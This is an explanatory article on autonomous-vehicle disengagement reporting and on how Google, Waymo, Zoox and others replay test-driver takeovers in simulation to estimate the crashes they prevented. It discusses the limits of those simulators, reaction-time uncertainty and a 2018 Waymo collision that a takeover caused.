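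Some journalists and independent observers criticized the reports but also defended them. Hawkins wrote that they could feel like the only scrap of transparency available, and described most of the companies' voluntary safety reports as slick marketing. Smith wanted companies to publish summaries of their testing with detail and context, but none had done so. In *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2020 update* (2020), the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski considered the numbers flawed and easy to game, but plotted them because they were the only official ones.

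This is a good answer to the complaint that the data were poor, since without them outsiders would have had only the companies' own publicity. It is a weaker answer to the incentive argument, because if publishing a score leads some drivers to wait too long before taking over, it also increases the risk to the public. Consumer Watchdog also added to the pressure by citing the counts as evidence that the cars "simply aren't ready" to drive without a person.

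Still, both sides' proposals would have given the public more information. Consumer Watchdog called for companies to disclose video and lidar records of crashes and to keep reporting after their cars entered commercial service. Koopman proposed reporting near misses and traffic violations. A state could require all of this without encouraging drivers to delay taking over, although companies would then have a reason to undercount near misses.

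### Has anyone measured the effect?

No published study appears to have measured whether the rankings changed drivers' behavior. The research that Seegert and colleagues review is mostly about the causes of disengagements and drivers' reaction times. California's reaction times covered only responses to the car's own alerts, so they could not show whether drivers hesitated over errors the car had not detected.

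Even clear evidence that drivers were taking over later would not establish that the company's score was the reason. Drivers may wait longer because the software has improved or because months of uneventful driving have made them complacent. Ward notes in his account of early research that drivers who distrust the system intervene sooner, and Song and colleagues report that researchers expect reaction times to lengthen as drivers grow comfortable with the car.

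The filings show that the incentive to keep the count low did not eliminate caution. Khan and colleagues found that test drivers were still making precautionary takeovers in 2022 and 2023, even though everyone knew the state would publish the totals. Toyota evidently tolerated a very poor score in 2020, when it reported 1,215 disengagements in 2,875 miles, or one every 2.4 miles. But companies that far down the table had little to lose. The incentive would have been strongest near the top, where one or two takeovers could change the order and the reports would not have recorded a driver's decision to wait.

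Companies that tested the same software in California and Arizona could have checked whether the count affected drivers by comparing how close they let a hazard come before taking over in each state. The end of disengagement reporting in April 2026 allows a similar before-and-after comparison, but only the companies have the recordings it requires.

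## How do developers work out what would have happened without the driver?

A company can use recordings of a drive to replay a takeover in a computer. Engineers remove the driver's intervention, let the driving software carry on, and see where it would have taken the car. They call this counterfactual simulation. If the simulated car touches another vehicle, a person or an object, the takeover counts as a simulated contact. Google, whose self-driving car project became Waymo in December 2016, published a count of simulated contacts in its first report to California.

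### Google's 13 simulated contacts

Google's report covered 424,331 miles in automated mode between September 2014 and November 2015. The cars switched out of automated mode many thousands of times, mostly for routine reasons, and Google reported 341 of these switches as disengagements. In 272 of them, the software detected a possible fault and handed control to the test driver. In the other 69, the driver took over and Google judged that safe operation had required the takeover.

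Google predicted contact in 13 of the 69 disengagements. It considered the other 56 significant for safety but very unlikely to have ended in contact. The car's own behavior caused ten of the 13 simulated contacts, including two with traffic cones, and another driver's reckless behavior caused the other three.

In *Google releases detailed intervention rates*, Templeton, who had worked on Google's car a few years earlier, quotes Urmson as writing that eight of the 13 simulated contacts occurred in about 53,000 miles in 2014 and only five in about 370,000 miles in 2015. Google also reported driving 230,000 miles from April to November 2015 without a simulated contact, a figure Templeton called "cherry-picked". But 29 of the 69 takeovers came in the last five months, so drivers were intervening for safety more often while the replays predicted fewer contacts. Better software could explain the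 fall in contacts, but so could drivers taking over earlier.

Google had already used the simulator to help choose the 69 takeovers, so 13 out of 69 is not the share of all takeovers that prevented a crash. Waymo (2016), the company's filing for the following year, describes the process. Whenever a driver took control, the car recorded the circumstances and flagged them for review. Engineers then replayed the incident, and could run thousands of variations in which the car and other road users moved at slightly different times, speeds and angles. The results helped them determine which events were significant for safety.

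Drivers also took over to make the ride more comfortable, to keep traffic flowing, or because they were unsure about the car or a nearby cyclist. Most of those takeovers never reached the state's form, so simulated contacts made up a much smaller share of all takeovers than 19 percent (13 of 69). If the simulator wrongly predicted that a takeover had been unnecessary, the public record could also omit a failure that the driver had caught.

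Google published no simulated outcomes for the 272 detected failures. Templeton wrote that these failures did not generally lead to simulated contacts, and presumed that a less capable backup system would have taken over. He may have been right, but Google's 13 simulated contacts all came from the 69 takeovers by drivers, so its figures do not cover the detected failures.

Detected failures are also harder to replay. After an ordinary takeover, engineers can let the software keep driving in the replay. When the software itself has given up control, they have to assume what a car without a driver would have done next, such as stopping in its lane or pulling over. By 2020 Waymo's cars had a second computer that could stop them if the main one failed, so the same fault could end differently in a later car.

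Waymo's 2016 filing listed 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, and its rates imply that drivers initiated about 80 of them. The main text describes the simulator but gives no count of simulated contacts. Consumer Watchdog's *Look What’s Making Self-Driving Cars Freak Out* quotes a similar description from a Waymo filing, in which the company said it could replay each incident. In these descriptions, Waymo told the public that it was running replays but left out the kind of results that Google had provided the first time.

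### How Waymo replays a takeover

In 2020, Waymo published a much fuller account of its driving in Arizona. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove with test drivers around Phoenix in 2019, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, and 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. In the paper, a disengagement is any switch out of automated mode, a much broader definition than California's.

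A replay starts just before the driver takes over. Waymo gives the simulation the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at that moment, along with its recorded sensor data, and lets the driving software continue. For the published results, Waymo used the software version that was running in the car that day. Engineers had improved later versions by studying these same takeovers, so using the newest one could have made the 2019 cars look safer than they were.

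The simulation covers a few seconds of driving. Waymo then checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If it doesn't, the replay predicts no contact. If it does, a collision is possible but not certain, because the other road users still move as they did when a person was driving the Waymo car.

Schwall and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Waymo car that slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk, with another vehicle behind it. The test driver sees that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the vehicle behind has no reason to slow down. In the replay, the Waymo car keeps slowing, but the recorded vehicle behind continues at its original speed and runs into it. A real motorist would probably have braked after noticing the car slow down.

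When Waymo finds an overlap, it therefore replaces the other road user's recorded path with one from a model of how people avoid collisions. In the example, the simulated following driver reacts to the slowing car after a realistic response time by braking, swerving or both, within the limits of what people can do. Waymo has separate models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, and for different situations, such as a vehicle braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstruction. It calibrated them with recordings of real collisions and near-collisions.

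Waymo then checks again whether the two simulated paths meet. In the published results, each model produced a single response to each situation, so each takeover ended in either contact or no contact. People differ in how quickly they notice a hazard, and Waymo also works with models that produce a range of responses, but it chose the simpler kind for the paper.

Waymo models human reactions only if the first check finds an overlap, so this step can remove a takeover from the list of possible contacts but cannot add one that the first check missed.

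The way other vehicles are modeled to react can greatly change the number of simulated collisions. *AETHER* (2026), which describes a testbed for driving software, compared four research programs in the same scenes with traffic that could react and with recorded traffic that could not. Across 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the program's fault fell by about 28 per 100 runs when traffic could react, while collisions that were its fault changed little. With recorded traffic, 98 percent of the 200 not-at-fault vehicle collisions were rear-end crashes. The test car had braked hard shortly beforehand in only 6 percent, so most of the crashes did not result from sudden braking. These figures cannot be applied to Waymo's much shorter replays of takeovers, but they show why a developer cannot simply count overlaps with recorded traffic as collisions.

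Waymo grades any remaining contact by the likelihood of injury, based on what the car hits, the speed and angle of the impact, and the resulting change in each vehicle's velocity. The grades come from ISO 26262, an international vehicle safety standard, and range from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (critical injuries possible). Waymo places a contact in S1 if someone has at least a 10 percent chance of a minor or worse injury.

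The grade covers only the first impact. The simulation does not model later ones, such as a car being pushed into a second vehicle. Schwall and colleagues justify this with police data for similar roads, where 99 percent of collisions that began between two vehicles had no later impact worse than the first. The figure was 95 percent for fatal collisions.

### What the 2019 replays found

Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts, and the replays predicted contact in another 27 cases where the driver took over and no contact occurred. In two of the 20 actual contacts, the driver took over before the impact, and the replay predicted a moderately more severe impact without the takeover. Waymo counted these two as simulated contacts and gave them the more severe grade, so the paper's main totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

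| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---:|---:|
| S0, no injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no airbag deployed or expected to deploy | 1 | 8 |
| S1, airbag deployed or expected to deploy in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| S2 or S3, more serious injuries | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In the two reclassified cases, the driver made the contact less severe but did not prevent it, so drivers may have prevented 27 contacts. VentureBeat included these two cases when it reported 29 disengagements that would probably have ended in an accident without the driver.

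The actual and simulated contacts were mostly of different kinds. Rear-end collisions made up 14 of the 18 actual contacts but only two of the 29 simulated ones. In all 14 actual cases, another vehicle hit the back of the Waymo car. Of the simulated contacts, 14 were angled collisions, which typically involve crossing or turning vehicles, and nine were sideswipes. The actual contacts included only one of each.

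This is probably because a test driver can do little about a vehicle approaching from behind while the car waits at a red light, but has more options when someone cuts across the road ahead. If so, the number of actual angled collisions is low partly because the drivers prevented some, and counting only real crashes would have made the automated system look better at handling these situations than it was.

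In four of the simulated angled collisions, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on, where the rightmost lane split in two or had just merged with another. A motorist then tried to pass it on the right. The test driver took over each time, but in the simulation the Waymo car turned and the two vehicles collided. Passing on the right was risky, but the repeated pattern suggests that the software also had trouble anticipating it.

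In other cases, the simulated car responded to the danger but could not avoid contact. One night, a vehicle drove the wrong way toward a Waymo car in the Waymo car's lane. In the replay, the Waymo car braked to a complete stop before the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. Waymo kept the other driver's recorded path because it assumed the driver was too impaired or tired to react. In another replay, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign, and the Waymo car braked from 44 to 31 mph before the impact.

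The most severe contact in the set was simulated. A motorist turned left across the path of a Waymo car at an intersection with traffic lights. The car slowed by 12 mph before the impact. Waymo rated the impact close to the boundary between severity classes S1 and S2.

Schwall and colleagues say that nearly all 47 contacts, including all eight in which an airbag deployed or would have deployed, involved an error or traffic violation by another road user. Google attributed ten of its 13 simulated contacts in 2014 and 2015 to its own car. The software had presumably improved since then, but the two results are hard to compare because the company made both attributions itself and the cars were driving in different places.

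Even when another person makes a mistake, the automated system may not have done everything it could. Waymo predicted that its software would not have avoided a contact in 27 cases where the test driver did. In some of these cases, the driver made up for another person's mistake rather than the software's. Waymo says its drivers should be better than ordinary motorists at avoiding collisions, since the company selects and trains them and their only task is to watch.

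In the replays, more than 99.9 percent of disengagements ended without contact. The paper does not state the total number of disengagements, but if 27 contacts made up less than 0.1 percent, Waymo's cars must have had more than about 27,000, or at least one every 226 miles. In California that year, under the narrower definition, Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles.

Those 27,000 or more disengagements included routine ones, so the percentage does not mean that only one cautious takeover in a thousand mattered. Schwall and colleagues say that only a tiny fraction of the disengagements were related to safety, but do not give the number. Google's 19 percent is much higher than Waymo's figure of less than 0.1 percent mainly because Google divided by a small, selected group of takeovers, while Waymo divided by every switch out of automated mode.

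The published results also leave out near misses. Waymo looks for these in its replays, but the paper lists only contacts. A replay in which the car just misses a cyclist therefore counts the same as one in which it drives along an empty street. VentureBeat pointed out that Waymo had also left out earlier years and its other test locations, some of which had more difficult weather.

### Replay at other companies

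Companies other than Waymo also replayed takeovers. According to *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, "more sophisticated teams" rebuilt the situation in a simulator to find out what would probably have happened. Applied Intuition (2021), which sells simulation tools to developers, announced a product for exploring what might have happened if the test driver had not intervened, and said customers were already using it.

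Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* distinguishes open-loop replay, which only plays back a recording, from closed-loop replay, in which the software's decisions change the simulated car's path. Open-loop replay can show that the software lost track of a pedestrian, for example, but not whether the car would have stopped in time, because the car still follows the path it took in reality. In closed-loop replay, engineers can also change the scene, perhaps by adding a pedestrian or reducing visibility, to see how close the original event was to ending differently. Applied Intuition is right about this limit of open-loop replay, though it has an interest in selling the more advanced tool.

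Even a closed-loop replay can leave the surrounding traffic on its recorded path, as Waymo's first check does. Suo (2023) wrote in *MixSim* that the self-driving industry still relied largely on replays in which other road users did not react. Suo was proposing an alternative and so had reason to emphasize the weakness. If the description was accurate, many developers were getting false contacts like the one in Waymo's pedestrian example, unless staff reviewed the results and removed them.

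When Vogt complained about cautious takeovers at Cruise, as Jalopnik reported, he also made an assumption about what the cars would have done without the driver. An outsider would need the replay or the recording to check that assumption.

In the first year of California's reports, Google gave more detail than several other companies. Templeton's review of those filings lists total disengagements for Delphi, Nissan and Volkswagen, but no simulated outcomes. Delphi had 405 disengagements in 16,600 miles, and Templeton inferred from the breakdown that only a few were system problems.

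In an August 2026 account of its safety assessment, Zoox says it replays recordings from its fleet with its latest software and uses machine learning to select rare and dangerous events (Zoox, 2026). It also searches artificial driving scenarios for the conditions most likely to cause a crash and weights the results by how often its cars encounter such conditions on the road.

Zoox replays events with its latest software, so its replays measure something different from Waymo's 2020 results. Suppose a driver took over because the car was about to turn into a cyclist, and engineers then fixed the error. In a replay with the new software, the car would wait for the cyclist. That result helps Zoox decide whether to release the update, but it does not show whether the driver prevented a crash. To find that out, Zoox would also have to replay the event with the old software.

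The company combines the risks from its driving software, vehicles and operations into an estimate of how many miles its cars will drive per collision, injury and death. Before it allows driverless operation, it also tests the software on the road with people monitoring the car. Its published account does not include the number of takeovers it has replayed or the number that ended in simulated contact.

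Zoox told Axios (*How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026) that it compares its predictions with what happens on the road and that 3 million miles of driving had given it high confidence in them. Axios cautioned that publishing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, does not prove that a robotaxi is safe. The Next Web (*Zoox has shown its safety workings*, 2026) noted that Zoox's framework relied on analysis because the company had driven far fewer miles than Waymo, which had passed 100 million miles over a year earlier. Zoox had recalled all its robotaxis three weeks before it published the framework.

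### How Waymo uses the results

If replaying an individual event reveals an error that the test driver caught, Waymo's engineers use the replay to develop a correction. They also add the event to a library for testing later versions of the software.

The company also combines the results to estimate how a whole fleet would perform without test drivers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways of doing this. Waymo can run new software through simulations of entire recorded drives, which lets engineers test many miles quickly. It can also run the software on public roads with a test driver and simulate only the moments after a takeover. The second method is slower, but the estimate depends much less on simulation because the software controls a real car for nearly all of the distance.

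Waymo also tests cars on closed courses to check the simulator. If a simulated car brakes hard, for example, engineers need to know that a real car would slow down by the same amount. These tests help the simulator predict the Waymo car's own motion more reliably. Webb and colleagues acknowledge more uncertainty about how other people, especially pedestrians, would react.

Replays were still part of Waymo's release decisions in 2025. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new version is ready. One, called Predicted Collision Risk, combines actual collisions with simulated ones and near-collisions from testing and earlier operations. Waymo estimates a collision rate per million miles at each level of severity and compares it with a rate for human drivers adjusted to similar conditions. It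 also compares the new version with earlier ones.

No single criterion decides whether a release is approved. Other criteria cover how well the car avoids collisions that another road user starts, how it behaves around pedestrians and cyclists, and whether it obeys traffic laws. A committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a safety board makes the final decision. The board can also approve a release with limits on where the cars may drive and how many miles the fleet may cover.

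Zoox adds its estimated risks into one total, which must meet the company's target before a release. Waymo's staff instead weigh the twelve criteria together, because, as Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2025, a complete numerical total was not yet achievable for such a complex system. Zoox's approach gives a clearer threshold and leaves less to staff judgment than Waymo's, but a mistake in the simulated collision rate would carry through to the total.

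Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, the human benchmarks or the simulated collision counts behind the criterion. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company uses data from cars already in service to check whether its predictions were right. To repeat that check, an outsider would need the predicted collision rate for a particular release and data on the crashes that followed.

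## Does a simulated crash mean that the driver alone prevented a real one?

A takeover was necessary if a crash would have followed without it, with everything else unchanged. Lawyers use much the same test, called but-for causation, to decide whether someone's act caused an injury. A simulated contact is evidence that the takeover was necessary, but the simulation depends on a prediction of what the car and the people around it would have done next.

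Replaying a scene with "everything else unchanged" can mislead, because other people respond to a takeover. Suppose a cyclist stops because the test driver brakes. Without the takeover, the cyclist would have ridden into the car's path, but a replay that uses the cyclist's recorded path keeps the cyclist out of the way. *AETHER* reports a small error of this kind, in which using recorded traffic undercounted the collisions that the driving programs caused. A fair replay starts from the scene at the moment of the takeover, including everyone's speed and attention, and recalculates their later movements.

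A simulated crash suggests that a real one would have happened without the test driver's takeover, but it doesn't show that the takeover was enough by itself to prevent it. For example, an oncoming car might drift over the center line, and the test driver might swerve toward the curb while the other motorist notices and steers back. If both maneuvers were needed to avoid a collision, a replay without the takeover would end in contact. So would a replay without the motorist's correction, but Google and Waymo had no reason to run one.

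A driver can also fail the test despite having stopped the car. If a separate emergency-braking function would have activated half a second later and stopped the car in time, the driver's braking was not necessary to prevent the crash.

A replay simulates the rest of the event without the driver, so a simulated contact means that someone had to intervene at some point, though not necessarily when the driver did. A driver who took control three seconds before the predicted impact may have been able to wait another second.

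### What else could have prevented the crash

Suppose a test car drifts toward the next lane and the driver steers it back. If the driver had not intervened, the software might have detected the drift and corrected it. A motorist in the next lane might have braked or moved over. Or the lane might have been empty, and the car would have drifted into it without hitting anything.

A replay would predict no contact in any of these cases. It would show that something other than the driver would have prevented a crash, but not what. The software's own correction is a designed safeguard that engineers can test and expect to work again in similar conditions, whereas the empty lane is luck. The motorist's reaction is somewhere in between, since all traffic relies on people reacting to one another, but a company cannot be sure that the next motorist will be looking at the road.

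Engineers can separate these cases by changing the scene and rerunning the replay, for example with a vehicle in the empty lane or a motorist who reacts more slowly. If the car now makes contact, it had avoided contact before only because circumstances were favorable. Waymo told California in 2016 that it could run such variations, but it gave no results.

This distinction affects how to read the 56 takeovers for which Google predicted no contact in its first report. Consumer Watchdog's *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes* includes Google's admission that in each case it had identified some aspect of the car's behavior that "could be a potential cause of contacts in other environments" or situations. Google evidently considered these real errors, made in places where they would not have caused contact. At least some of the 56 probably ended harmlessly in the replay by luck. In others,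 the software might have recovered by itself, but too slowly for a busier street. Google did not publish a breakdown.

The 56 takeovers were precautionary in the sense that no crash was likely, but unlike takeovers in which the car was doing nothing wrong, they involved an error by the car. An error that is harmless on an empty road becomes dangerous when a large fleet repeats it, because one of the cars will eventually make it when someone is in the way.

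### Why the answer is a probability

Whether another person would have reacted in time is often a matter of chance. Suppose an automated system mistakes a plastic bag for something solid and starts to brake hard. The test driver takes over at once and keeps the car moving at 15 meters per second (about 34 mph). A motorist is following 20 meters behind at the same speed. If the test driver had done nothing, the motorist might or might not have braked in time to avoid hitting the back of the car.

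If both vehicles brake equally hard, they need the same distance to stop once their brakes are on. The follower also covers some distance before braking, equal to the speed multiplied by the reaction time. Contact follows if that distance is greater than the gap:

15 m/s × reaction time > 20 m, which means a reaction time of more than 1.33 seconds.

A follower who reacts in 1.0 second travels 15 meters before braking and stops 5 meters short, but one who reacts half a second later travels 22.5 meters before braking and crashes. If both vehicles brake hard, slowing by 7 meters per second every second, the impact happens at about 13 mph, which would dent both cars and could hurt someone.

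A simulator that always uses a 1.0-second reaction time predicts no crash, and one that always uses 1.5 seconds predicts a crash. Both reaction times are realistic, because people differ. Suppose that 20 percent of drivers would take longer than 1.33 seconds to react, too long to avoid the crash. Each takeover of this kind then has a 20 percent chance of averting a crash, so 100 of them avert about 20. The count of crashes averted by the test drivers would be 0 with the 1.0-second simulator and 100 with the 1.5-second simulator.

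Across a varied set of takeovers, some of these errors cancel out, but not necessarily all of them. A model of a typical motorist counts a situation as harmless if a typical motorist could have handled it, even if a slow one would have crashed. If each of Google's 56 non-contact events had a one-in-ten chance of contact, they would add 5.6 expected crashes to the 13 simulated ones. If any of those 13 crashes were less than certain, the expected total would be lower.

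Waymo's Arizona results have the same problem because they rest on a single modeled response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues chose this approach for transparency and simplicity, and suggest that assigning probabilities could improve it. They expect errors in both directions. The other person might have behaved differently and avoided some of the simulated contacts, while some takeovers with no simulated contact might have been collisions if the other person had been distracted at the critical moment.

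In one simulated contact, the Waymo car slowed almost to a stop during a left turn, and the vehicle behind was traveling too fast and too close for its simulated driver to respond successfully. The replay predicted an impact at 16 mph. As in the plastic-bag example, a quicker motorist might have hit the car more gently or not at all, but simulating only one response doesn't show those outcomes.

In the other simulated contact, a vehicle swerved in front of the Waymo car and braked hard with nothing ahead of it, apparently out of hostility. The simulated Waymo car braked fully and touched it at a relative speed of 1 mph. With a slightly larger gap, the two would not have touched, yet this contact counts the same as the left turn in Waymo's total of 29 simulated contacts. Waymo partly corrects for this by grading severity, and it places the 1 mph contact in the class with no expected injury.

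Waymo made the same simplification when it studied fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers one at a time with Waymo's software. The software avoided a collision in 82 percent of the simulations where it replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. Each simulation had only one outcome, and the researchers did not model uncertainty in the reconstructions or in the software's performance, so the 82 percent is not the software's chance of avoiding any particular crash.

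### Simulating a range of reactions

Researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology have since built a model of human collision avoidance that produces a range of outcomes (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*). The model simulates a driver who judges another vehicle's motion from its apparent size and how fast that size is growing. At each step, it generates several ways the other vehicle might move, giving more weight to those that follow traffic rules. It also adds up evidence that the driver's current plan is failing. When the evidence reaches a threshold, the model compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best of them.

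The predicted movements and the candidate plans are partly random, so repeated runs of the same situation can end differently. The share of runs that end in a collision is an estimate of the probability of a crash.

One of the published runs closely resembles the plastic-bag example. Two vehicles are traveling at 15 meters per second, 1.5 seconds (22.5 meters) apart, when the one in front brakes hard. The simulated driver behind takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking and another 0.6 seconds to gather enough evidence to change plans. Moving a foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds more, for a total of 1.4 seconds, and the driver stops in time.

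A 1.4-second reaction would be too slow for a 20-meter gap if both vehicles braked equally hard and the follower did not swerve. But people tend to react faster when the gap is shorter, and the model reproduces this. In 896 runs at various speeds and gaps, the simulated driver crashed only when the gap was half a second, the shortest tested. If real motorists were all as attentive as this simulated one, the 20 percent crash risk in the example would be a large overestimate.

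Schumann and colleagues also compared the model with people in driving simulators. In one experiment, an oncoming vehicle suddenly crossed into the participant's lane. When it came at a middling angle, heading straight for the participant, most of the 21 or 22 people crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3 percent of its runs. The model's collision rate fell to 51.6 percent when the researchers let it compare ten times as many plans. Its estimate of crash risk therefore depends heavily on how many plans a frightened person can consider in a second or two, which nobody can measure directly.

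The researchers had adjusted the model by hand to fit human behavior in the first two kinds of situation. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a third kind, in which a vehicle turned right into the driver's lane without yielding. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones.

The model represented unusually slow people less well. In the more urgent version of the third test, about a tenth of the human participants crashed without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model does not include distraction. Its reaction times also varied less than people's, since every run used the same settings. The outcome of the plastic-bag example depends on these slow reactions. Reporting a range of outcomes is more honest than giving a single answer, but the range can still leave out the motorists most likely to crash.

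### The wrong-way driver

In one of Waymo's most serious simulated contacts, a vehicle going the wrong way late at night hit the stopped Waymo car. Waymo assumed that the other driver was impaired or fatigued and would not have reacted, so a better range of reaction times would not have shown whether a real collision would have happened.

The recording shows only what the other road user did after the test driver took over, not how they would have responded to a stationary car straight ahead, so it is reasonable to guess, but not certain, that the test driver alone prevented a crash. If there was a 30 percent chance that the other road user would have stopped or steered around the car, the takeover prevented 0.7 crashes on average, not one.

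Waymo's assumption made its software look worse, which is some evidence that the company acted in good faith in this case. Still, only five of the published simulated contacts were severe enough for Waymo to expect an airbag to deploy, and one of those five depends on a judgment about a stranger's condition. The takeover may well have been necessary, but it did not correct an obvious mistake by the software, which had brought the car to a complete stop.

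### When the replay leaves the recording

The simulated car's own behavior is also uncertain. A replay starts with sensor data recorded while a person was driving. If the test driver swerved left and the simulated car goes straight, cameras on the simulated car's path would have had a different view. They might have captured a pedestrian who is hidden behind a truck in the recording.

Software can redraw the scene from the new position, with some loss of accuracy. *AETHER* measured the loss in 17 recorded scenes by testing how well two research driving programs detected objects.

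| Images given to the program | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real camera images | 0.380 | 0.202 |
| Redrawn, on the recorded path | 0.265 | 0.170 |
| Redrawn, 3 meters to the side | 0.242 | 0.149 |

Three meters is roughly the width of a lane. Both programs lost more accuracy from the redrawing than from the move to the side, and the other six redrawing methods in the comparison gave even lower scores. A program that detects less in a simulation than on the road may fail to brake for something it would have detected on the road. The test driver would then be wrongly credited with preventing a crash that would not have happened.

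*AETHER* addresses this by marking each moment of a simulation as trusted or not. A moment is trusted only if the car is close enough to its recorded path for the program to detect objects nearly as well as it does on the path, and is pointing within 10 degrees of the recorded direction. Each simulated collision is then labeled to show whether the images were still reliable. Such a label would also be useful for takeovers. Waymo's replays last only a few seconds, which limits how far the paths can diverge, but a car can cross a lane in that time. Schwall and colleagues do not explain how Waymo adjusted the recorded sensor data once the paths separated.

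Outsiders cannot check these results by rerunning the events, because they would need the recordings, the driving software, the simulator and the models of other people's reactions, which Waymo describes as proprietary. The company has published the kinds of factors in its reaction models, such as response time and braking ability, but not their values. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a contact would disappear if the other driver reacted a quarter of a second sooner.

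Consumer Watchdog asked Google to release any video of its reported takeovers, along with the technical data. An outsider could use speeds and distances from such data to do at least the kind of calculation in the plastic-bag example, even without Google's software.

### How well do simulators match reality?

Researchers cannot directly check a simulator's prediction that a crash would have happened. They test simulators on events that did happen, and have to assume that the results also hold for events that did not.

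Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. They distinguish false confidence, when a simulator misses failures that would occur on the road, from false alarms, when it produces failures that would not. When a takeover is replayed in simulation, false confidence would make a real catch look unnecessary, and a false alarm would make it look as if the driver had prevented a crash that would not have happened.

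Of the 235 studies, 132 compared simulation with reality directly or under matched conditions. Only 34 reported safety outcomes, and 26 of those reported collision rates. Three reported safety distances or near misses. But 107 studies compared sensor data or object detection. Researchers have therefore tested whether sensing and detection in simulation match reality much more often than whether crashes happen in simulation when they would happen on the road.

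Practitioners have similar doubts. In a survey described in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 50.68 percent of the follow-up responses indicated that simulation may not fully capture real-world conditions, such as changes in lighting and sensor noise.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has published one of the most favorable results. The company recreates a real drive in its simulator, runs the same software version there, and measures how much the simulated truck's path differs from the real one. Its realism score is 100 times one minus the average relative distance between the two paths. In *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025), the company's founder reports a score of 99.7 percent and calls it "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully reproduces real driving.

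That claim is too strong for judging takeovers. The five examples in the post are routine lane changes and merges, with scores from 99.0 to 99.8 percent, and none is a near-crash. A small average error can also matter in an emergency. If the error is measured relative to the length of the drive, 0.3 percent over 300 meters is 0.9 meters, enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

Matching individual events is still the right approach because, as Urtasun points out, a simulator can produce the right total number of hard brakes for the wrong reasons. The simulated truck might brake for pedestrians who are not there, while the real one brakes for scraps of tire it has misidentified. A company could similarly test its takeover replays by starting them at moments when the driver did not intervene and checking whether they reproduce what happened next. Waymo's real contacts in Arizona would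 make a small but demanding test set. The company could also use the size of the errors to help correct its estimate of how many crashes its drivers had prevented.

Urtasun's warning about averages also applies to simulated road users. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest for traffic models, scores models on how closely their simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the score combines measures such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object and time to collision, and typically gives double weight to collisions and to leaving the road.

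Two leading models, CAT-K and SMART, score about 0.96 on the collision measure, according to *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026). The paper also explains why such scores can make a model look better than it is. In a long simulation, some models do not keep adding vehicles as others leave, so traffic thins out and there are fewer chances to collide.

Even a model with a high score can fail badly in a particular scene. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) describes a six-second simulation of a large intersection by SMART, which had the contest's highest realism score. Vehicles turning left failed to yield to oncoming traffic, and several collisions followed within two seconds. If a developer had used SMART to replay a takeover at that intersection without the test driver's intervention, a simulated crash might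 have been due more to the model's errors than to the driver's absence.

*DriveE2E* (2025), a test for driving programs, uses recorded traffic, which cannot react to the program, and notes that models that do react may be unstable or unrealistic. Waymo's two-step method, which uses a reaction model only when recorded paths overlap, is a sensible compromise. It keeps the modeled part short, but that part covers the moments when people behave least typically.

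Models learn mostly from ordinary driving, in which emergencies are rare. In late 2025, *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) still described creating realistic safety-critical scenarios with reacting traffic as an underexplored problem. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces one attempt to address it, CrashSim, which models how people's response timing and braking develop before a collision. CrashSim came closer to real crash statistics than the other methods compared.

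CrashSim's developers examined the last four seconds before impact, about as long as a takeover replay has to cover. A generator that reproduces collisions well shows how crashes unfold, but judging a takeover also requires knowing how many similar situations end without a crash.

### When a takeover causes a crash

A takeover can also cause a collision that the automated system would have avoided. Waymo said this happened in Mountain View, California, on October 19, 2018.

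The company described the collision in the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), which it was required to file. A Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 mph in the second lane of El Camino Real when a car on its left began moving into its lane to avoid a box truck blocking two lanes. The test driver took over "out of an abundance of caution" and began moving right, into the third lane. A motorcyclist traveling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane from behind the minivan to overtake it. The motorcycle and the minivan's right rear corner collided, and the injured rider was taken to the hospital.

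In *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, wrote that the test driver had not seen the motorcyclist move over. He said the automated system was tracking both the car and the motorcycle and had correctly predicted what each would do. According to Waymo's simulation, the system would have slowed, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided a collision.

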